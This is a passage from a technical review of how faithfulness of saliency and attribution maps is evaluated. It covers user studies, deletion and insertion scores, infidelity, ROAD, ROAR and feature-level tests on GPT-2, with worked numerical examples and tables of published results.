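In the third test, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the biased classifier's outputs, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. They presumably learned from the maps to watch the background, though a bounding-box score would have counted highlighting the background as an error. This result is the best evidence for faithfulness that any of the four questions can give, because participants would have learned the wrong rule from a map that hid the background.

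The ranking changed from task to task. The gradient was joint last of the six methods on huskies and joint first on leaves, and only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no map on both. None of the six helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a map shows which regions the model uses but not which features within them matter. If the map highlights the ears for both species, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape the model associates with a red fox. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

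A faithful map can therefore fail this test, and a coarse map may beat a finer one because it is easier to read. Colin and colleagues intend the measure to combine faithfulness with understandability. That is reasonable for choosing a tool, but a low score doesn't show that a map is unfaithful.

The protection also disappears if the map stays in view. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps and named the class they thought the model was focusing on. The proposed method improved their accuracy, confidence and trust. But a detector that outlined the dog when given the label "dog" could also do well, regardless of which parts of the image the model had used.

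### Improving a decision

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether an image classifier's labels were right. Each person judged 30 images that counted towards the result. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw something else. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, and another saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that maximises the class score. A third saw control maps from a detector of conspicuous objects that ignored the classifier. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images, half of those because the researchers had altered them to fool it.

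| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet (general objects) | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Control map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The control map did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets, so accuracy in this task can't identify the faithful map. A map could help just by pointing at the object. A ranking would also need to cover plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which Nguyen and colleagues dropped after a pilot because the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

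In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Shown Grad-CAM maps for a bird classifier, participants believed 72.4% of its correct predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones. In a harder task, they saw maps for four candidate species, with the names hidden, and had to pick the right one. They did so 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that such maps aren't yet reliable aids to decisions. The results are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a faithful map of a wrong prediction shows what caused the error, and that may look convincing.

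*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for having people grade vague qualities on fine scales, which different people do very differently. The criticism is about explanations built from example image patches, but it also seems to apply to the five-point trust ratings in other studies.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps that measured how well people predicted a model's behavior or classified images. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 26 found some benefit, 33 some null effect and 14 some harm. These counts overlap because one study can report several outcomes. The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rank methods with user studies. However, only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical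 analyses, and small samples may account for some of the null effects.

### Whether automatic scores track human performance

An automatic score could replace a user study if it predicted how well people do with a map. Nguyen and colleagues tested the pointing game, IoU and a third score based on bounding boxes. The IoU of Grad-CAM maps on general objects had the highest correlation with people's accuracy, 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For Extremal Perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between similar scores and participants' confidence in a prediction.

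These figures probably understate the relationship, because only about two people in the study by Nguyen and colleagues judged each image with each kind of map. Accuracy based on two answers is noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The correlations are also across images within one method, so they don't show whether the scores would rank a set of methods in the same order as people do.

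Colin and colleagues did compare methods, using deletion as their automatic score. Deletion hides the pixels a map ranks as most important first and records how fast the model's output falls. The score had a weak and possibly negative relation to utility, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. The evidence for a negative relation is thin, because it comes from six methods on two tasks where maps helped at all. Even a well-established negative relation could mean either that deletion measures faithfulness poorly or that faithful maps are hard to use.

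Results are similarly discouraging for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) correlated seven automatic metrics with people's ratings and found that the strength and direction of the correlations varied considerably across datasets.

### What a study costs

Paying participants is often the smallest expense in a user study. One Grad-CAM study by Kim and colleagues cost $70, which is consistent with paying 50 people $12 an hour for about seven minutes each. They say the main obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design the study and build its interface, and they released their code to reduce both. Their studies had approval from a university ethics board, as did Colin and colleagues' experiments. This review comes before any data collection and isn't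 much shorter for a small study.

User studies become expensive because each combination of method, model, dataset and task needs its own study. Comparing the eight methods described at the start on three models, three datasets and two tasks takes 8 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 studies. At $70 each, they cost about $10,000, and together they need 7,200 participants. Kazmierczak and colleagues had the same problem with 20 methods, seven model architectures, four datasets and six questions. Their 24 annotators produced 633,000 ratings, or about 26,000 each. If a rating takes five seconds, that is 37 hours of work per person, and they still rated fewer than half of the explanations available for each image.

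Fifty people per study may also be far too few. The standard formula for comparing two separate groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ²

Here n is the number of people per group, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their scores, and δ is the true difference between the group averages. The two constants correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Extremal Perturbation beat Grad-CAM by 1.27 points on general objects, with standard deviations of 6.88 and 8.11. If those are the true values,

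n = 7.84 × (47.3 + 65.8)/1.61 ≈ 550

The study had a little over 30 people per method. With 30, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 5.4 points, which is larger than the gap between any two conditions in the study's table for general objects. Fully ranking eight methods takes 28 pairwise comparisons, and a cautious correction for that many tests doubles the number of people needed per method to about 1,100.

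At 550 people per study, the 144 studies need 79,200 participants. Nguyen and colleagues paid $10.20 an hour. At that rate, if each session lasts 20 minutes, participant pay comes to about $270,000. Each new method adds 18 studies, 9,900 people and $34,000, if the old results remain usable.

Showing every method to the same people requires far fewer participants, because differences between people cancel out. If people's scores with two methods correlate at 0.5, about 280 people in total can replace the two groups of 550. But Nguyen and colleagues decided against this because switching between kinds of explanation makes the task harder, and Colin and colleagues did too because people carry over what they learned from one method to the next. Using separate groups also lets researchers add a method later without testing the old ones again.

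The inventors of a new method tend to run their own new study. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 people compare its explanations with those from two older methods in a matching task. The *MorphoSHAP* study differed in its images, comparison methods and question, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking. Developers can also generate thousands of different explanations by varying a method's settings, as Nauta and colleagues note, and no user study could test them all.

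Experts are harder to recruit in large numbers. Testing 550 of them for 20 minutes each would take 183 hours of their time per method. Müller found that only 8.8% of studies included domain experts. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five using Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six using similar training images averaged 76.67%. That difference is about twice its standard error, so it could still be due to chance.

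### Usefulness as the purpose

Some researchers reply that an explanation is meant to help people, not to be faithful, and that a score computed without people can't show whether it helps. Colin and colleagues point out that a printout of all of a model's parameters would be entirely faithful but useless. Nauta and colleagues report a related view from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who think automatic measures are most appropriate after user studies have shown that people can understand that kind of explanation.

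No automatic score can fully replace user studies. To find out whether maps help radiologists catch more tumours, a researcher has to observe radiologists using them. But usefulness can't replace faithfulness either, because people use maps for different things. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow needs a faithful map. Someone deciding whether to accept a label may get just as much help from an object detector's map. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a map if its staff made better diagnoses with it, as long as nobody thought it showed what the diagnostic model had used.

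## Scoring a map by removing the features it highlights

Most automatic scores test a map by changing the input and measuring how the model's output changes. If a classifier relies on a dog's face, hiding the face should lower the score for "dog" more than hiding the lawn does. Software can repeat this test on thousands of images, but the choice of reference value, which replaces the hidden pixels, can change which map scores highest.

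### Deletion

Deletion ranks the features from highest attribution to lowest. It replaces the top feature with a reference value, runs the model and records the output. It then replaces the next feature as well, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking for L steps. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarise the fall as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

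AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k replacements, so the drop at k = 0 is always zero. The final score is the average over all test images, and higher is better. Many papers instead report the average output and call it the deletion area. This equals f(x) − AOPC, so lower is better. Both versions depend only on the order of the features, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the score.

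Samek and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), compared it with the gradient and deconvolution, which runs a network backwards to trace visual patterns. LRP passes the output score back through the network and splits it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. The researchers replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. With 5,040 images per dataset and ten repetitions, each ranking took about five million runs of the model.

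LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. On one of them, the gradient did worse than a random ordering of the squares. The same classifier's gradient maps beat random ordering, at least initially, on photographs from the collection it had trained on. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients are unreliable on photographs unlike its training data. This matters for the test too, since a photograph with random squares in it is also unlike the training data.

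### Related scores

Least-relevant-first deletion starts from the bottom of the ranking. With a good map, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a smaller average drop is better. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them from the top of the ranking down, so a higher average output is better. The two tests produce the same images if they use the same reference value, because restoring the top 30% of an image is the same as deleting the bottom 70%. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, omits least-relevant-first deletion for this reason.

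Tests on text often use two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both are computed from a set R, usually the k features with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when R is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only R is kept.

Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the features' attributions and the drops in the model's output when each feature is replaced. Features are replaced one at a time, and each is restored before the next is replaced. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, computed it from 100 randomly chosen pixels because testing every pixel would have taken too long. A variant replaces groups of features and compares each drop with the group's total attribution.

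Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues generalised this variant in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). Their score, infidelity, is the average squared error when the map is used to predict how random changes to the input change the output. Unlike deletion, it depends on the attribution values and not just their order.

| Score | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Average drop as features go, most relevant first | Higher |
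| Least-relevant-first deletion | Average drop as features go, least relevant first | Lower |
| Insertion | Average output as features return, most relevant first | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without R) | Higher |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(only R) | Lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation of φᵢ with f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced) | Higher |
| Infidelity | E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²] | Lower |

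In the table, φ is the list of attributions, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and E is the average over random changes I. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that choosing among the scores is not a neutral measurement decision.

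### Three winners in the worked example

We can compute all of these scores by hand for the earlier three-feature model, f = 4·min(a, 1) + b² + 5c, at the input (2, 1.5, 0.2). From most to least important, the gradient ranks the features c, b, a; gradient times input ranks them b, c, a; and Integrated Gradients ranks them a, b, c.

With zero as the reference value, the drops for a, b and c are 4, 2.25 and 1. Deleting the features in the order given by Integrated Gradients therefore produces total drops of 0, 4, 6.25 and 7.25, which average 4.375. Deleting them in the order given by the gradient produces total drops of 0, 1, 3.25 and 7.25, which average 2.875.

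| Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, reference (0, 0, 0) | 2.875 | 3.1875 | **4.375** |
| Least-relevant-first deletion, same reference | 4.375 | 4.0625 | **2.875** |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature, same reference | 1 | 2.25 | **4** |
| Sufficiency of the top feature, same reference | 6.25 | 5 | **3.25** |
| Faithfulness correlation, same reference | −1.00 | −0.30 | **1.00** |
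| Deletion, reference (1, 0, 0) | 1.875 | **2.1875** | 1.375 |
| Infidelity, noise with standard deviation 0.1 | **0.0003** | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Each of the three maps scores best on at least one test. Integrated Gradients scores best on every test that replaces features with zero. If the reference value of a is 1 instead, gradient times input scores best on deletion, because replacing a no longer changes the output and Integrated Gradients ranks a first. If the test adds a little noise to every feature, the gradient scores best.

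If Integrated Gradients used the second deletion test's reference, it would return (0, 2.25, 1) and rank the features b, c, a. Its score would improve to 2.1875, tying with gradient times input. A method can therefore score better just by using the same reference value as the test.

Infidelity has a similar bias, and here the mathematics gives the winner in advance. When the noise is small and has the same variance σ² for each feature, infidelity is approximately

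σ² · Σ (φᵢ − ∂f/∂xᵢ)²

This is the squared distance between the map and the gradient, so no other map can score better than the gradient. The gradient's own score is not quite zero because b² curves slightly. Yeh and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for changes to one feature at a time. They also show that other choices of I make occlusion or Shapley values the best-scoring map, once the attributions are in suitable units.

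Yeh and colleagues advise comparing slopes, such as the gradient, separately from contributions, such as Integrated Gradients. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from zero converts it into an average slope. Gradient times input becomes (0, 3, 5) and ties with the gradient. Integrated Gradients becomes (2, 1.5, 5), and its infidelity falls from 0.33 to 0.06, still worse than the gradient's.

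Changing the perturbation reverses this result. If the test sets one randomly chosen feature to zero instead of adding noise, the converted Integrated Gradients map predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of 0. The gradient predicts drops of 0 for a and 4.5 for b, but the true drops are 4 and 2.25, and its infidelity is about 7.

Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against human judgements. They trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to guess from maps whether a model used the picture or the caption. People were right 88% of the time with a map designed to minimise infidelity and between 47% and 53% of the time with three standard methods, which had higher infidelity. But the researchers had designed the best map by hiding the left or right half of the image, where the picture and caption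 were, so its design used information about the possible answers that the other methods did not use.

### When deletion and insertion disagree

In the worked example, deletion ranks the maps the same way whether it starts with the most or the least relevant feature. This always happens when each feature affects the output independently of the others. Reversing the order turns early removals into late ones, so the two average drops add up to the total drop, which is 7.25 here. If a map's average drop is one point larger when the most relevant features are removed first, it is one point smaller when the least relevant are removed first, and both changes count as improvements.

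Redundant features break this link. Take the score 6·max(p, q) + 4r with p = q = r = 1 and zero as the reference value. Either p or q alone is enough to keep the 6 points from the first term. Suppose one map ranks the features p, r, q and another ranks them r, p, q. Under deletion, the average outputs are 6.5 and 5.5, so the second map scores better, because removing p first doesn't change the output while q remains. Under insertion, the averages are 6.5 and 6, so the first map scores better, because restoring p alone brings back 6 points.

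Neither map is wrong about the model. Deletion favours features the model needs, while insertion favours features that are sufficient on their own. A photograph of a dog has many redundant features, since a classifier may recognise the animal from its face or body alone.

Many researchers combine the two scores by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its main measure of faithfulness and computes it with two kinds of replacement, because the curves are sensitive to that choice. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses it alongside the separate scores to compare methods on vision transformers. In the redundant example, the difference is 0 for the map that ranks p first and 0.5 for the one that ranks r first. If r were worth 2 points instead of 4, the second figure would be −0.5, and the map that ranks p first would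 score higher. The difference gives equal weight to two kinds of importance, which faithfulness doesn't require.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) keeps insertion and deletion scores separate. In its tests of maps for models that outline objects in photographs, insertion ranked the methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps. The paper therefore uses insertion as an extra diagnostic and does not rank methods by it alone.

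### The off-distribution objection

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with half its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the model wasn't using the blanked pixels.

The strangeness of the altered images can affect the ranking because it may not lower the output equally for every map. A speckled gradient map removes isolated pixels all over the photograph, while Grad-CAM removes one smooth region. If speckle itself lowers the classifier's output, the gradient map can score well on deletion for a reason unrelated to what it highlights.

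*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested this by adding random noise to a comparison of attribution methods. It concludes that isolating pixels and losing their information both contribute to the fall in output. A deletion curve alone can't separate the two effects.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They repeated the deletion test on ImageNet photographs, filling the removed regions in many different ways. With the replacements that damaged the classifier's output most, a random ranking of image regions beat established methods, whether they removed the most or the least relevant regions first. A test that a random ranking wins is unlikely to be measuring faithfulness. The paper also describes how blanked squares can push a classifier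 towards particular classes, such as "checkerboard".

Samek and colleagues used random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and because they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. This definition of relevance is coherent, but it covers the model's behaviour on pictures it will probably never be given in use. A developer who wants to know why the classifier got an ordinary photograph wrong may not care about that behaviour.

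### Blur and inpainting

The usual response to the objection is to make the replacement look more natural. *Disentangling Hallucinations*, for example, deletes pixels by blurring them and starts insertion from a blurred copy of the whole image. Blur avoids sharp artificial edges, but it leaves colours and rough shapes. If a classifier can still recognise a blurred dog, blurring the dog barely lowers the classifier's output for "dog", so a faithful map gets a poor score.

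*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) measured this kind of leftover information. It split images into segments and coloured in more and more of them, using eight colouring schemes. Filling each segment with its own average colour changed the classifier's output less than filling them all with the same colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew with the number of segments. This makes sense because many small segments in their average colours form a coarse copy of the photograph. With one pixel per segment, filling them in would leave the photograph unchanged.

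Inpainting fills a hole by continuing the surrounding picture into it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple version in a deletion test of occlusion, LRP and Integrated Gradients on two image classifiers. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell by far the fastest at first, but the curve then stopped improving. The review links this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network, and notes that the other two methods did not encounter them. So a map can lower the output by finding pixels to which the network is oversensitive, even when the image has no obvious artefacts.

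More realistic inpainting also changes what the test measures. Suppose that b is always 7.5 times c in the data for the three-feature model. A good inpainting program would use c = 0.2 to fill in b = 1.5, the original value. The drop for b would be zero, although the model adds 2.25 points for it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature independently of the others and replacing it with values that fit them, and note that the two give the same result only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are never independent, so the two methods give different results on images.

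### ROAD

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, proposed a cheap form of inpainting for their evaluation procedure, ROAD (Remove and Debias). They call it noisy linear imputation. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

(sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

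The weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours have values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and the diagonal ones have 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, the missing pixel gets the value 1.8/6 + 1.2/12 = 0.4. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each one's equation includes the other's value, so the software solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact linear pattern.

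Rong and colleagues trained a separate network to detect which pixels had been filled in. It made almost no errors when the fill was one fixed value and many more with noisy linear imputation. Their main concern was that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, which is a problem for tests that train a second model. A fill that is hard to detect should also make the image less strange.

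Their comparison with retrained models checks this more directly. Altered images are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on them, so if unfamiliarity has little effect, scores from the original and retrained models should rank the maps similarly. With a fixed fill, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 when the most relevant features were removed first and 0.09 when the least relevant were removed first. With noisy linear imputation, it was 0.84 and 0.94. The correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders also rose, from about 0 to about 0.6. Skipping the retraining cut the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

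This is good evidence that the fill removes much of the distortion, at least on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and Rong and colleagues report supporting results on larger pictures of food. But the comparison was narrow, because all eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, a modified gradient. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the ranking is right, and Rong and colleagues note that the two removal orders may measure different strengths of a map.

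The fill may also favour blocky maps. If a map highlights isolated pixels, the software can restore them almost perfectly from their neighbours, so the model's output hardly falls. If it highlights a solid region, the software has to guess most of the interior. Yeh and colleagues similarly note that removing random pixels loses very little information because the surrounding pixels remain. In their own tests on photographs, they removed whole squares.

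### Comparing forty ways to remove a feature

Researchers could also agree on a fixed way to remove features, so that their results are at least comparable. Blücher and colleagues tested how much the choice of removal method affects the results. They combined five kinds of fill, four region counts from 25 to 5,000 per image, and two classifiers, which gave 40 set-ups. In each one, they used 100 photographs to rank six attribution methods and a random map.

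Deletion produced 17 different rankings, and least-relevant-first deletion produced 23. Blücher and colleagues note that someone promoting a particular method could in principle choose the set-up in which it does best. They add that inventors of new methods commonly use these tests to show that their method is superior.

To compare the fills, they removed random regions and measured how much of the original class's probability remained on average. They took a high value as a sign that the classifier copes with the altered images. The kind of fill affected this value much more than the number or shape of the regions did. The best fill came from a diffusion model, which generates realistic content for the gaps. Pasting in pieces of other training photographs did badly because it gave the classifier contradictory information.

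How strange an altered image looks to a person turned out to be a poor guide to how much it disrupts a classifier. Patches of constant colour had very different effects on two networks with the same architecture. One had been trained on heavily altered images and still classified pictures correctly when most of the image was missing. The same fill may therefore give a fair test for one model but not for another.

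Blücher and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a natural fill from one that leaves the class recognizable. If a diffusion model uses a dog's body to fill in a new face where the original was removed, the probability of "dog" stays high and the fill is scored as reliable, but a map that correctly highlights the face doesn't score any higher for it.

The recommended combined score, the symmetric relevance gain, is the average output when the least relevant features are deleted first minus the average output when the most relevant are deleted first. With the same reference value, this equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. A random map scores about zero with any fill, because both curves fall equally fast. With this score, the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups dropped to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The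 subtraction removes the part of the fall that any removal would cause, but not effects that depend on the shape of the regions removed for a particular map.

In the final comparison, on 25 regions per image, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same inpainting as the test. With the least suitable fill they scored 0.40, still ahead of LRP at 0.35, the gradient at 0.25 and Integrated Gradients at 0.23. Matching the test's fill helped, as it did in the three-feature model, but Shapley values ranked first even without it. Even with a different fill, the method resembles the test, because both remove groups of regions and record the output.

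Researchers can avoid filling with some models, such as vision transformers, which can process an image with some of its patches missing. Blücher and colleagues found that one such model responded to missing patches much as it did to patches filled by the diffusion model. For video, *READ* reports results both with the removed regions set to the clip's average and with only the remaining pieces entering the model. Dropping patches avoids artificial colours, but incomplete inputs may still be unusual for a model trained only on complete ones.

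### Controlling how many words remain

In text, deleting a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write. Two scores, Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness), instead remove words at random, using each word's attribution, a number between 0 and 1, as a probability. If a word has an attribution of 0.9, Soft-NS keeps its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) 90% of the time and otherwise sets it to zero. The score then measures how close the model's probabilities for the next word stay to the original ones. Soft-NC keeps that embedding only 10% of the time and measures how far the probabilities move.

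Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favors methods with high average attributions. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random attributions. Random attributions had the second-highest Soft-NS of the eight sets of attributions compared, presumably because the model could still read so much of the review.

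Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the new values average a target π. Suppose one method gives four words attributions of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Both rank the words the same way, but the test keeps an average of 1.2 words with the first set and 2.4 with the second. For π = 0.3, the first set needs no change. Raising the second to the power of about 2.74 gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, so the test again keeps 1.2 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

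After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency for both of the main language models in the study. The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness, where random attributions still beat three of the eight methods on average for one model and two for the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

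No method was clearly best at sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness. They acknowledge that its attributions suit soft scores better than ordinary insertion and deletion. They also acknowledge that inputs with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text, so the off-distribution objection applies here too.

### Intervening inside a language model

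In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) moved the test from input words to features inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number represents a feature, which ideally tracks one recognisable pattern. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features for the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model.

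The researchers trained two small classifiers, or probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. They computed attributions for the probes' outputs with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed features inside GPT-2, either setting one to zero (ablation) or adding a set amount to it (steering), and recorded how much each change shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

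For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) but much less with the effects of steering. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP attributions correlated at 0.28 with the size of the effects, and Integrated Gradients did equally well. None of the methods significantly predicted whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they have found the features with causal effects.

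They also edited 100 sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activity had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the changed feature ranked higher only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect.

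These results don't show that SHAP was unfaithful, because the attributions explained the probes while the interventions tested GPT-2. The researchers did this deliberately to find out whether a feature matters to the language model. But a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use when it predicts the next word, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test.

The poor results for direction may also come from averaging. For the simpler, linear probe, the averaged SHAP attribution of a feature is

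(probe weight) × (mean activity in 2,000 test sentences − mean activity in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference between their means is zero. The sign of that difference, and therefore of the attribution, is largely due to chance. Even a faithful method would be expected to produce a correlation near zero, and the study found −0.05. The probe weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects. SHAP attributions for single sentences don't have this problem, and they predicted direction better than the averages did.

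## Scoring a map by training a second model

Researchers can answer the off-distribution objection by using a more natural fill or by training a new model on the altered pictures. In the second approach, the pictures are no longer unfamiliar to the model being tested, and researchers measure how well it does with the remaining pixels. They have also trained second models for other purposes, such as standing in for a person who reads an explanation. In each case, the score depends on the second model's accuracy, and that model may not rely on the same features as the first.

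### ROAR

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain). ROAR starts with a trained classifier and a map for every training and test image. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image, say the top 30%, with the average colour. It then trains a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates better maps, because it means the new network could not find the same information in the remaining pixels.

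The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order still reduced accuracy quickly, as a good ranking would. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

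The main experiment compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They trained five networks on each of the 540 resulting datasets, or 2,700 networks in total.

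When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, networks retrained on the altered ImageNet photographs still classified 63.53% correctly, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on intact ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Most of the fall in an ordinary deletion test with this fill can therefore come from the unfamiliarity of the altered photographs rather than from lost information.

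The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks, in percent, after the removal of 90% of the pixels.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
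| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than both control maps. The same was true at most other levels of removal, although guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, networks trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as with intact images.

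SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the controls on all three datasets. Like SmoothGrad, both compute gradients g₁, …, gₙ at a pixel for n noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance:

(1/n) · Σ gⱼ² and (1/n) · Σ gⱼ² − ((1/n) · Σ gⱼ)²

If a pixel's gradients in four noisy copies are 3, −3, 3 and −3, SmoothGrad gives the pixel an attribution of 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give it 9. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the reason for future work.

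The basic methods did no better than random partly because the study ranked pixels by signed attribution, which put pixels with strongly negative values last and left them in the image. The original gradient maps by Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which gives the same order as absolute values, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

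### How the shape of the removed region affects the score

Many researchers adopted ROAR, and others soon found faults in it. The first is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a blank patch on that side. The new network can classify the picture from the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

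They describe this leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M is the mask showing which pixels are missing, and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

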